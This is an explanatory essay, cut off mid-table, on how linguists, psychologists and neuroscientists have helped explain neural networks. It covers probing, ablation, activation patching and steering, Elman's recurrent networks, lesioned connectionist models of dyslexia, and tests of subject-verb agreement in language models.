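# What linguists, neuroscientists, psychologists and other domain scientists have contributed to understanding the inside of AI models

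## Outside scientists and the parts of a model they study

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn from text. Computer scientists design and train most neural networks, but linguists, psychologists, neuroscientists, biologists and physicists have also studied how they work, some of them since the 1980s. Training leaves a network with billions of numbers that no person chose, so its makers then have to find out how it arrives at its answers. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, observe that this problem is unfamiliar to computer scientists, but cognitive scientists have faced it with the human mind for about seventy years.

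### From text to a prediction

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list that includes whole words, punctuation marks and fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything. The model then swaps each token for a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

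A layer consists of units, which many authors call neurons. At each step of processing, each unit holds a single number, called its activation. The network computes this number by multiplying each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adding the products and applying a fixed function to the sum. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers in a layer. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every token, so someone studying how a model handles a particular sentence will usually start with the activations.

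Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Through successive layers, the numbers that represent a word come to reflect its context. For example, the numbers for "bat" may lose their connection with animals if "baseball" appeared earlier.

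The last step converts the final activations into a probability for every token on the list. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". Training consists of making such predictions on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, which turns a text completer into a chatbot. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that such a system only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what the network does.

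### Behavioral and internal evidence

Behavioral evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs alone. A researcher might supply "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", will wrongly favor "is". Success on many such sentences suggests that the model has learned something about grammar, but Millière and Buckner urge caution, citing cognitive science's distinction between performance (how a system does on a task) and competence (the ability the task is meant to measure). A model can do well because the test items were in its training text or because some superficial cue points to the right answer. It can also do badly for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

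Internal evidence comes from reading or changing a model's activations or weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior by the computations inside it, depends on this evidence. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare the turn toward mechanistic interpretability with the change in psychology around 1960, when theories of mental representation displaced behaviorism, which sought to explain people by stimulus and response. They regard behavioral and mechanistic work as complementary.

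### Reading and changing three numbers

An invented network small enough to check by hand shows what the main internal methods can prove. Suppose that its last layer has three units and that it has only two words to choose from, "are" and "is". It computes a score:

score = 2 × (unit 1) − (unit 2)

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into the probability of "are". Unit 3 plays no part. "The keys to the cabinet" produces the activations (2, 1, 3), and "The key to the cabinet" produces (−1, 1, −3). A researcher facing a real network would not have the formula so conveniently at hand, and would have to infer it from experiments like these:

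| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence, untouched | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Singular sentence, untouched | −1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 5% |
| Plural, unit 3 set to zero | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Plural, unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Plural, unit 1 set to its average | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Singular, unit 1 copied from the plural run | 2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 95% |
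| Singular, 4 subtracted from unit 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 73% |

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as singular or plural, from activations. Here a probe could hardly fail. Unit 3 is positive for the plural sentence and negative for the singular one, and it separates them more widely than unit 1 does. The probe's success would prove that information about number is present in the layer. It would not prove that the network uses what the probe found, and in the case of unit 3 the network does not: with that unit at zero, the probability of "are" stays at 95%. (Probes have statistical pitfalls as well, since a flexible enough classifier can learn the task by itself, whatever the network holds.)

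Ablation means switching off a unit or a group of units to see what fails. With unit 1 set to zero, the network gives "are" a probability of 27% for both the plural and the singular sentence, so unit 1 is needed to distinguish this pair. Millière and Buckner cite a real counterpart, a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which damaged its subject-verb agreement.

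However, zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for a unit, and they consider the unit's average value slightly more principled. In the invented network, zero makes the answer lean toward "is", while the average, 0.5, leaves the odds even, which better represents a network that has lost the information.

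A part can also be needed for reasons that have little to do with the task being studied. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components responsible for a behavior, in five models and six tasks ranging from addition to science questions. For most tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But when the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with the other. Circuits made of individual units were far more specific to their tasks, but few of the same units recurred from one example of a task to the next. Researchers therefore need to compare an ablation result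 with at least two others, from removing random parts and from removing other tasks' circuits, before they can conclude much about the task itself.

Activation patching is a more targeted operation, in which the researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves activations from the Louvre run, writes some of them over the corresponding activations in the Colosseum run, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Patching isolates the difference between the two prompts, whereas an ablation would disturb everything a component contributes, including whatever marks the sentence as English. In the invented network, copying unit 1 from the plural run into the singular run raises "are" from 5% to 95%, so unit 1 is sufficient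 to change the answer.

A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a network answers "are" whenever either of two units signals a plural. Copying one unit into a singular run (patching) flips the answer, but ablating one in a plural run changes nothing because the other still signals the plural. If the network requires both signals, patching one unit changes nothing and ablating one flips the answer. Real models also contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when an ablation disables the usual ones, and cite work in which the replacements made up for about 70% of the lost effect, making an important part look much less important than it was. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) treats the difference between patching and ablation mathematically,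 for ablations of a model's weights. The effect of patching depends on how much a component differs between two runs, while the effect of ablation depends on how much it contributes in one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other.

Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation list, to its activations. Adding four times (0, −1, 0) to the singular run lowers unit 2 from 1 to −3 and raises "are" from 5% to 73%. This works even though unit 2 has the same value in both sentences and so carries no information about grammatical number. Steering here changes the answer through a quantity that the network itself does not use to tell singular from plural.

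Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same argument about refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, that establishes control under the tested conditions, but not that the model has an internal variable for refusal or that the method will work against new attempts to get around it. They also use the word "necessary" more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda, to make a claim about what would have happened on one specific input, which requires deciding what else to hold fixed. In a pilot study, they compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. That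 seems reasonable, since "the model encodes number" may describe only what a probe found but is easily read as a claim about what the model uses.

### Marr's three levels

Knowing that unit 1 matters does not explain, for example, why the network tracks number or how it picks out "keys" as the subject. A scheme from neuroscience separates these questions. David Marr, who worked on vision, argued in 1982 that one has to study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves and why (the computational level), the representations and procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Ku and colleagues illustrate the levels with bird flight. Aerodynamics defines the problem, flapping and soaring are different procedures for solving it, and muscles, bones and feathers carry them out. For the invented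 network, the problem is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, the procedure might be "find the subject and ignore nearer nouns", and the implementation includes unit 1 and its weight of 2.

Ku and colleagues use the scheme to sort tools for studying language models. At the computational level, they start from the training objective and ask what behavior it should produce. A system that learns by predicting text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where how common it is should make no difference. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that people write less often. They assign methods from cognitive psychology to the algorithmic level, such as studying patterns of error, judgments of similarity and word associations.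 They place activation patching at the implementation level, along with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, or nameable patterns. Under this scheme, researchers can do a lot of work at the computational and algorithmic levels with behavioral evidence alone.

Other authors sort the same tools differently. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, and says that where to draw the line between levels is "a choice that needs to be argued for". A longer essay version with the same title places circuits and ablation at the algorithmic level and keeps the implementation level for processors, memory and rounding errors. Davies and Khakzar put both probes and circuits at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks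 blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

Angelou's objection seems correct, and it suggests assigning Marr's levels to claims rather than to tools. Ablating unit 1 supports a claim about where the invented network stores grammatical number. Repeating the ablation on sentences with nouns in different positions could help support a claim about the procedure the network uses. Marr's scheme is still useful for noticing when someone mistakes an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

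### Who counts as a domain scientist

A domain scientist is a researcher who trained or works in a discipline other than computer science. Work on neural networks counts as an outside contribution if at least one author is a domain scientist or if the method was first developed in another discipline. For example, a computer scientist who ablates part of a network is following nineteenth-century neurologists, who inferred the function of a brain region from what a patient or an animal lost when that region was damaged. Such work is evidence that neurology's ideas were useful, even if no neurologist took part. A neuroscientist who joins an AI company, however, may use only methods that engineers developed, in which case the work shows that the discipline's graduates were useful but not that its ideas were.

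Authorship is also rarely clear-cut, because most teams mix disciplines. Ku and colleagues list departments of psychology and linguistics and a neuroscience institute, but six of the thirteen authors belong, either solely or jointly, to Princeton's computer science department. The paper by Joshi and colleagues has six authors, one of whom works at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biological research institute.

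Some domain scientists now work inside AI laboratories. Jack Lindsey, who did a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia University, leads the "Model Psych" team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to his MATS biography (*Jack Lindsey*). The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, has profiled a systems biologist at Anthropic (*Trenton Bricken*) and a computational neuroscientist who splits her time between Google DeepMind and Columbia (*Kim Stachenfeld*). Technology companies have sought neuroscientists for years, but Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* reported in November 2025 that the search had intensified, while cuts to federal research funding were pushing people out of universities.

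In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (Lindsey, 2026), an interviewer asked Lindsey how studying animal brains had prepared him for language models. He began, "I'm not sure it does", then described a habit the two fields share of asking how large numbers of simple units together produce a behavior. He was more definite about why he had changed fields. A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of neurons for a limited time and has to get the animal to cooperate, whereas a researcher can record every unit in a language model on any task, as often as they like. Researchers outside AI companies can do this only with models whose weights are public. Ku and colleagues note that university psychologists can study many of the leading systems only through their behavior.

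## Psychologists analyze and damage small networks, 1986–1999

Psychologists in the 1980s built and trained their own networks, so they could record every unit, a freedom that later drew Lindsey from animal brains to language models. Many of them called their approach connectionism. They wanted to explain memory, reading and grammar with large numbers of simple units, with knowledge spread across the weights between them. Their networks typically had only a few hundred units, but the psychologists usually could not tell from the weights how a network had solved its task. Most of the difficulty came from the hidden units, which sit between input and output and whose activations nobody specifies in advance.

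### Elman's next-word task

Jeffrey Elman, of the University of California, San Diego, wanted a network that could process a sentence one word at a time. Many earlier networks took in a whole sequence at once, with a separate group of input units for each position. This limited the length of the sequence, and a phrase became a different input if it began one position later. The simple recurrent network in *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) instead has a memory, a set of context units that hold an exact copy of the hidden activations from the previous step. The hidden units receive this copy along with the current word, and the output units predict the next word. The network is trained on this prediction, much as language models are today. Because each hidden state depends partly on the one before it, traces of a word can last for several steps.

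In one experiment, Elman ran 200 sentences together into a stream of 4,963 letters without spaces and trained a network to predict the next letter. Its errors were large at the start of each word and shrank as the word went on, so they gave a rough guide to where words begin. Elman argued that the letter sequence contains information about word boundaries and that a simple network can extract it. He did not offer this as a model of how children learn words.

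For his best-known experiment, Elman used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He coded each word as a list of 31 numbers, all zeros except a single 1, so that "cat" was no more similar to "dog" than to "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and went through the text of about 27,500 words six times. Because the next word could not be predicted exactly, Elman compared the network's output with how often each word followed the same opening in the text. The two matched closely, with an average cosine of 0.916 (a cosine of 1 would mean identical proportions).

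Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network once more, saved the hidden activations at every step and averaged them for each word, which gave him 29 lists of 150 numbers. He turned these into a tree using hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items into groups, then the most similar groups into larger ones, until everything is connected. The network had been given no labels for word categories, but the tree had one large branch for verbs and another for nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they required an object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

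### Tony Plate's warning

A footnote in the same paper credits Tony Plate with pointing out that the averaging was dangerous. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so the average activations for those words could look alike even if the network had learned nothing.

An invented, untrained network shows how. Four of its units register the current word ("boy", "girl", "see" or "chase") with a 1, and four more register the previous word with 0.5. In its text, nouns and verbs alternate, and every combination is equally common. The average activations for "see" and "chase" differ in the units for the current word but match in the units for the previous word, because both verbs follow the same nouns. "See" is therefore closer to "chase" (a distance of 1.41) than to "boy" (1.50), and a clustering program would put the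 verbs on one branch and the nouns on another.

Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual occurrences and check that each was closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words. Elman did this for the whole text. He reported that every occurrence fell within its own word's branch and that the tree was otherwise the same. But the invented network also passes this check. Two occurrences of "see" are at most 0.71 apart, while occurrences of different words are at least 1.41 apart. If the program measures the distance between two groups by averaging over their members, it still groups the verbs together.

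Elman's follow-up therefore does not establish how much of the tree came from learning. The accuracy of the predictions shows only that his network had learned a good deal about word order. A similar doubt applies to another of his tests, in which he put a new word, "zog", everywhere that "man" could occur and found that it took the place of "man" in the tree. Context alone might explain much of that result. Repeating the clustering on an untrained network would have tested this directly, but Elman did not report doing so.

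### A sentence as a path

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, moved from the single-clause sentences of 1990 to sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", built from a vocabulary of 23 items. To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", a network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes "Mary" and "chases". It also has to register that "chases" already has its object, so the next word should be a verb rather than another noun. The network failed to learn the task when Elman trained it on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start, but it succeeded when he began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75%.

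Clustering shows which states are alike but hides the order in which the network passes through them. To follow a sentence from word to word, Elman used principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the recorded activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Suppose that a network has two hidden units and reads "boy who dogs chase walks" and "boys who dogs chase walk", with these activations:

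| Sentence and stage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, after "boy" | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plural, after "boys" | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Singular, after "chase" | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Plural, after "chase" | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Singular, after "walks" | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Plural, after "walk" | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

Neither unit tracks grammatical number by itself. Unit 1 is 3 at one point in the singular sentence and 4 at one point in the plural sentence, but 6 and 1 at other points. The first principal component runs along the sum of the two units, tracks progress through the sentence, and accounts for 90% of the variation. The second runs along their difference and accounts for the other 10%. It separates the singular sentence from the plural one until the main verb, after which number no longer matters.

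Elman found much the same thing in a network with 70 hidden units. The network's states for sentences with singular and plural subjects stayed apart along the second principal component throughout the clause "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb, although the network had never seen those sentences in training. On a plot of the first and eleventh components, a simple clause traced a path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause repeated the path in a shifted position, and a clause inside that one shifted it again. The pattern blurred after about three levels of embedding.

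These plots have the same weakness as a probe because they only show activations. Elman picked out components that lined up with grammar, but he did not change the activations along them to see whether the network's predictions changed.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a theory of thought must specify both which concepts are active and how they combine. In a network with one unit each for "boys", "dogs" and "chase", the same three units would be active for "boys chase dogs" and for "dogs chase boys", so nothing would record who was chasing whom.

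Elman replied that hidden states need not work like a list of active concepts. In his network, nouns produced different patterns as subjects and as objects, and how far a clause's path through the hidden states shifted depended on how deeply the clause was embedded. He compared words to the numbers of a combination lock, whose effect depends on what came before. This seems a good answer to the charge that activations can only list concepts. It is much weaker evidence about language in general, because the vocabulary was tiny and the network lost precision after three levels of embedding. Elman said he had tested generalization only in a limited way.

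In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) of Carnegie Mellon University trained the same kind of network on a task whose correct solution they already knew. They generated strings of letters from a finite-state grammar, a diagram of a few numbered nodes joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to end spells out a string such as "TXS". Each letter appears on two arrows, so the network has to keep track of its position in the diagram to predict which letters may come next. With only three hidden units, the network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical.

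When they clustered the hidden states of this network, each cluster corresponded to a node of the grammar. A network with 15 hidden units performed just as well, but its states did not match the nodes so neatly. Several nodes had more than one cluster, depending on the route by which the network had arrived. Behavioral evidence could not have revealed this difference. The authors' term "graded state machine" refers to the way such a network can be in nearly the same state after two different histories, with a slight shading that preserves the difference. (They also noted that hidden patterns differ with history even before training, which supports Plate's concern.)

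The shading allowed a network to connect distant letters. In another grammar, the last letter had to match the first, with other letters in between. The network got the last letter right 75% of the time when the letters in between had the same statistics whatever the first letter was. It scored 100% when the first letter slightly changed those statistics during training, even on test strings without that difference. The researchers argued that natural language offers many such cues, since a plural subject changes which words are likely to come between it and its verb.

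### One lesion, several symptoms

Other psychologists learned about networks by damaging them. Their main test case was deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. A patient may read "river" as "ocean" (a semantic error), "scandal" as "sandals" (a visual error) or "shirt" as "skirt" (an error of both kinds). Nearly all patients who make semantic errors also make visual ones. Neuropsychologists usually drew reading as a diagram of boxes and arrows, so they had to assume that these patients had damage in several places.

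In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trace a different explanation to a 1986 experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words from their spellings. Removing single hidden units made only 1.4% of its responses wrong, but 59% of these errors were the exact meaning of another word. These words resembled the correct ones in spelling or meaning more often than they would by chance.

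Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice followed this up in 1991 with a network that converted the spellings of 40 short words into their meanings. It had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as "made of metal". Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back. The network processed each word in seven steps, during which the clean-up units helped turn a rough first version of the word's meaning into the exact pattern.

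After training, they removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and repeated each kind of damage ten times at each severity. They counted the network's output as a response only if it was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to that meaning than to any other word's. For the word "cat", "cot" counted as a visual error, "dog" as semantic, "rat" as mixed and "mug" as unrelated. Lesions at all but one location in the network produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings caused relatively more semantic ones. But damage to the clean-up system, which had no direct connection to the letters, also caused visual errors.

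Hinton and Shallice explained this with attractors. An attractor is a pattern that a network settles into from any sufficiently similar starting pattern, and those starting patterns make up its basin. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so "cat" and "cot" start from similar rough guesses at meaning. Training shapes the basins so that the two words end far apart. One lesion can produce both symptoms by distorting the basins. The starting pattern for "cat" may then fall into the basin of "cot", or into that of "dog", whose attractor is close to that of "cat" because the two words have similar meanings.

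Plaut and Shallice tested whether this mixture of errors depended on the details of one network. They changed the connections, used a different training method and added a second network to pronounce the answers. The mixture persisted as long as the network still had working attractors beyond the point of damage. Damaged networks also made some stranger errors. One turned "plan" into "tart", apparently by way of "flan", much as a patient had read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony".

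### Does imitation explain?

In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey questioned whether a network explains a mind by imitating it. A researcher who trains a network to read and then damages it may find that it makes the same errors as a person with brain damage, but still not know why either makes them.

Plaut and Shallice made a similar complaint about the 1991 network, writing that "there is little understanding of what underlying principles are responsible" for its success. By varying the design, they found that this success depended on the attractors but not on most of the wiring. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) defended the approach with a network that reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors people make when reading degraded words. They traced the pattern to the network's attractors and suggested that normal adult reading may involve attractors too.

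This reply works for the network, because researchers have now explained the network by more than its resemblance to people. For human readers it provides only a hypothesis, since some other mechanism might produce the same errors. Researchers who study language models for their own sake don't need to extend the explanation to people, because they want to explain the network itself.

### Double dissociation

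If a patient can do one task but not another, the failed task may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite problem. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes one such pair. Patient KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and have traditionally concluded from it that the brain has a separate module for each task, here one for spelling rules and one for whole words.

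A network of Plaut and Shallice casts doubt on that inference. They trained it on 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, in pairs with similar spellings such as "tart" and "tact", and gave the concrete words more features of meaning. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words better, but one, known as CAV, did better with abstract words. The network showed both patterns:

| Damage | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
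|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units removed | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections from meaning units to clean-up units removed | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The network used both pathways for every word, concrete or abstract. Concrete words have richer meanings, so they got more help from the clean-up units and could better survive damage to the direct path from the letters. Severe damage to the clean-up system removed that help, but the network could still read many abstract words through the direct path alone. This account predicted that abstract words would be better organized by meaning than concrete words before clean-up began, but they were not. However, concrete words drove the clean-up units close to 0 or 1, while abstract words left them near 0.5, as expected if clean-up mattered less for abstract words. The title of Plaut (1995), *Double Dissociation Without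 Modularity*, states the general conclusion.

Bullinaria objects to the wording more than to the result. He and Nick Chater had found that, once they excluded artifacts of very small networks, networks without separate pathways produced dissociations in only one direction, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. Plaut's network does have pathways with different roles. A double dissociation may therefore indicate that parts of a network do different jobs, but those jobs need not match the two tasks the experimenter compared.

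A double dissociation can also appear in a system that isn't divided at all. Two tasks can draw on one shared resource at different rates, so that mild damage hurts one more and severe damage hurts the other more. Chance can also produce the pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-route network whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve of performance. If neuropsychologists mostly report their most striking patients, they may be collecting such tails. Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot, as a general principle, reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence. That seems right, and it applies equally when researchers ablate two parts of a transformer and find opposite deficits.

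### How the damage is done

Chance differences in training can also produce a deficit that looks meaningful. After one lesion to the connections from the clean-up units, Hinton and Shallice's network still read 75% of its food words but no more than 34% of any other category. In a patient, this might have looked like evidence of a special store of knowledge about food. The effect disappeared when they trained the same design again from different random weights.

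The method of damage can also affect the results. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found five common methods in the literature: cutting connections, adding noise to weights, removing units, adding noise to activations, and shrinking all the weights. Modelers had mostly treated these as interchangeable, but in a 2007 model of knowledge about objects, different methods simulated different diseases. Cutting connections caused a general loss of knowledge, as in semantic dementia, while adding noise to the weights harmed knowledge of animals more than of artifacts, as in patients with a form of encephalitis.

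The original data were not available, so Guest and colleagues repeated the simulations with two other sets of training data, each describing 48 objects by 216 features. One set reproduced the 2007 result. With the other, cutting connections harmed the naming of artifacts more than that of animals, whereas the 2007 model had shown a general deficit. They traced the different effects of the same damage to the same network design to statistical differences between the training sets, in how often features occurred together and how many features each object had.

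In a second model, a simple recurrent network that carried out routine sequences of actions, they found that every method of damage except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. The choice of method therefore matters more in some networks than in others, and a researcher who uses only one method can't tell whether it matters in theirs.

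## Linguists test whether networks learn grammar, 2016–2026

Elman's networks learned from a few dozen words. By the mid-2010s, much larger recurrent networks were learning from millions of sentences of ordinary text, and linguists and cognitive scientists began to ask whether they had picked up grammar or only which words tend to occur together. The question goes back at least to 1957, when the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Neither makes sense, but only the first is grammatical. As Futrell and Mahowald recount in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), he argued that a statistical model would rule out both, because neither was likely to have ever occurred in English.

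### Why agreement became the test case

Matching the verb to the nearest noun usually works in English, because the subject often stands right before the verb. It fails when an attractor, a noun whose number is the opposite of the subject's, comes between them, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet". Any number of words can separate the subject and verb, so checking a fixed number of preceding words isn't enough either. To choose the right verb form every time, a system has to find the subject, which depends on how the phrases of the sentence fit together. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg explain in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) that agreement therefore serves as an argument that people represent sentence structure.

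Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, already had a task for this. In 1991, Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked people to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". People sometimes chose a verb that didn't agree with the subject. They did so more often when the intervening noun was an attractor, meaning it differed in number from the subject, and plural attractors caused many more errors than singular ones. Researchers can run nearly the same experiment on a network by reading the probabilities it assigns to the next word.

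### Minimal pairs and surprisal

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, so researchers can attribute a difference in the model's response to that one change. Everything before the verb is the same, so they count the model as correct if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

Many studies report surprisal instead of probability. The surprisal of a word is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability in its context, measured in bits. Suppose a model assigns "are" a probability of 1/8 and "is" 1/32. The surprisal of "are" is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, and that of "is" is 5 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of 2 bits means "are" is four times as likely. Psycholinguists already used surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word.

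The sentences have to match closely because grammar is only one of many influences on probability. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, assigns "Snails died the old" a surprisal of about 49 bits and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 55. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

Even a minimal pair can mislead if the model is biased toward one of the two verbs. Futrell and Mahowald present results in which GPT-2 always gave the right verb a higher probability after a plural subject, but did so in only 79% of cases after a singular one (people score 85% on such sentences). But when the researchers kept the verb the same and changed the subject, "is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one. The subject's number therefore affected GPT-2's probabilities even where it got the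 answer wrong, and a general bias toward plural verbs probably explains many of its errors.

### Can a network learn agreement from text alone?

Linzen and colleagues studied a 50-unit long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network like Elman's but with gates that control what each unit stores. They first trained it directly on agreement, using about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia. The network read each sentence up to the verb, predicted whether the verb was singular or plural, and then received the correct answer. On new sentences, it was wrong 0.83% of the time.

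Even a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence had an error rate of just 4.2%, so most sentences require very little grammar. The harder sentences were more informative. When there were four attractors between subject and verb, the full network got 17.6% wrong, while networks that saw only nouns got up to 84% wrong.

The results were much worse when Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word. Its error rate was 6.78% overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google, with about a billion weights, had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that a network needed more direct instruction.

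Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues largely overturned this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs with up to 650 units per layer to predict the next word in about 80 million words of Wikipedia text, and carefully tuned the training settings. On the earlier study's test sentences, their English network greatly outperformed Google's and came close to the network with direct training. They credited the tuning but did not establish which differences mattered. The earlier failure was evidently due to the particular networks tested rather than a limit on what networks can learn from predicting words.

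They also wanted to exclude help from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose the plural because dogs bark and neighborhoods do not. So they replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The networks chose the right form this often:

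| Who was tested | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian network | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Italian speakers | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| English network | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew network | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian network | 96.1% | 88.8% |

The Italian network scored 6.6 percentage points lower on the nonsense sentences than on the originals, and Italian speakers scored 6.1 points lower. A simpler model based on counts of sequences of up to five words scored 52.8% on the Italian nonsense sentences, little better than guessing. The English figures are the least reliable because they come from only 41 original sentences, some of them ambiguous.

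### The dispute over shallow heuristics

Nonsense words remove meaning but leave word order intact, so a network that simply made the verb agree with the first noun would get many of these sentences right without representing grammatical subjects. In 2018, Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues, and separately Linzen and Brian Leonard, suggested that such heuristics explained at least part of the networks' success.

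A network that relies on the first-noun rule should make errors on sentences where the rule fails. The rule works for "The toys of the boy", where the verb belongs to "toys", but not for "The toys that the boy", where the next verb belongs to "boy". Linzen and colleagues had already given their directly trained network 40 openings of each kind. It made no errors on the first kind and three on the second. The first-noun rule would have produced 20 errors on the second kind, because the two nouns differed in number in half of the openings, so the network must have been using a better method. But when the opening was longer, such as "The houses that the man from the office across the street", it wrongly predicted a plural verb.

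Researchers also broadened the tests beyond agreement. The title of a 2019 paper by Richard Futrell and colleagues, *Neural language models as psycholinguistic subjects*, sums up the approach: write controlled sets of sentences, as for a reading experiment, and measure surprisal where one would measure a person's reading time. One widely used design concerns filler–gap dependencies. In "I know what she liked", the word "what" (the filler) is understood as the object of "liked", so the usual place for an object is empty (the gap). Ethan Wilcox and colleagues measured in 2018 whether a network links the two. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

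| Opening | Surprisal of "it" | Surprisal of a period |
|---|---|---|
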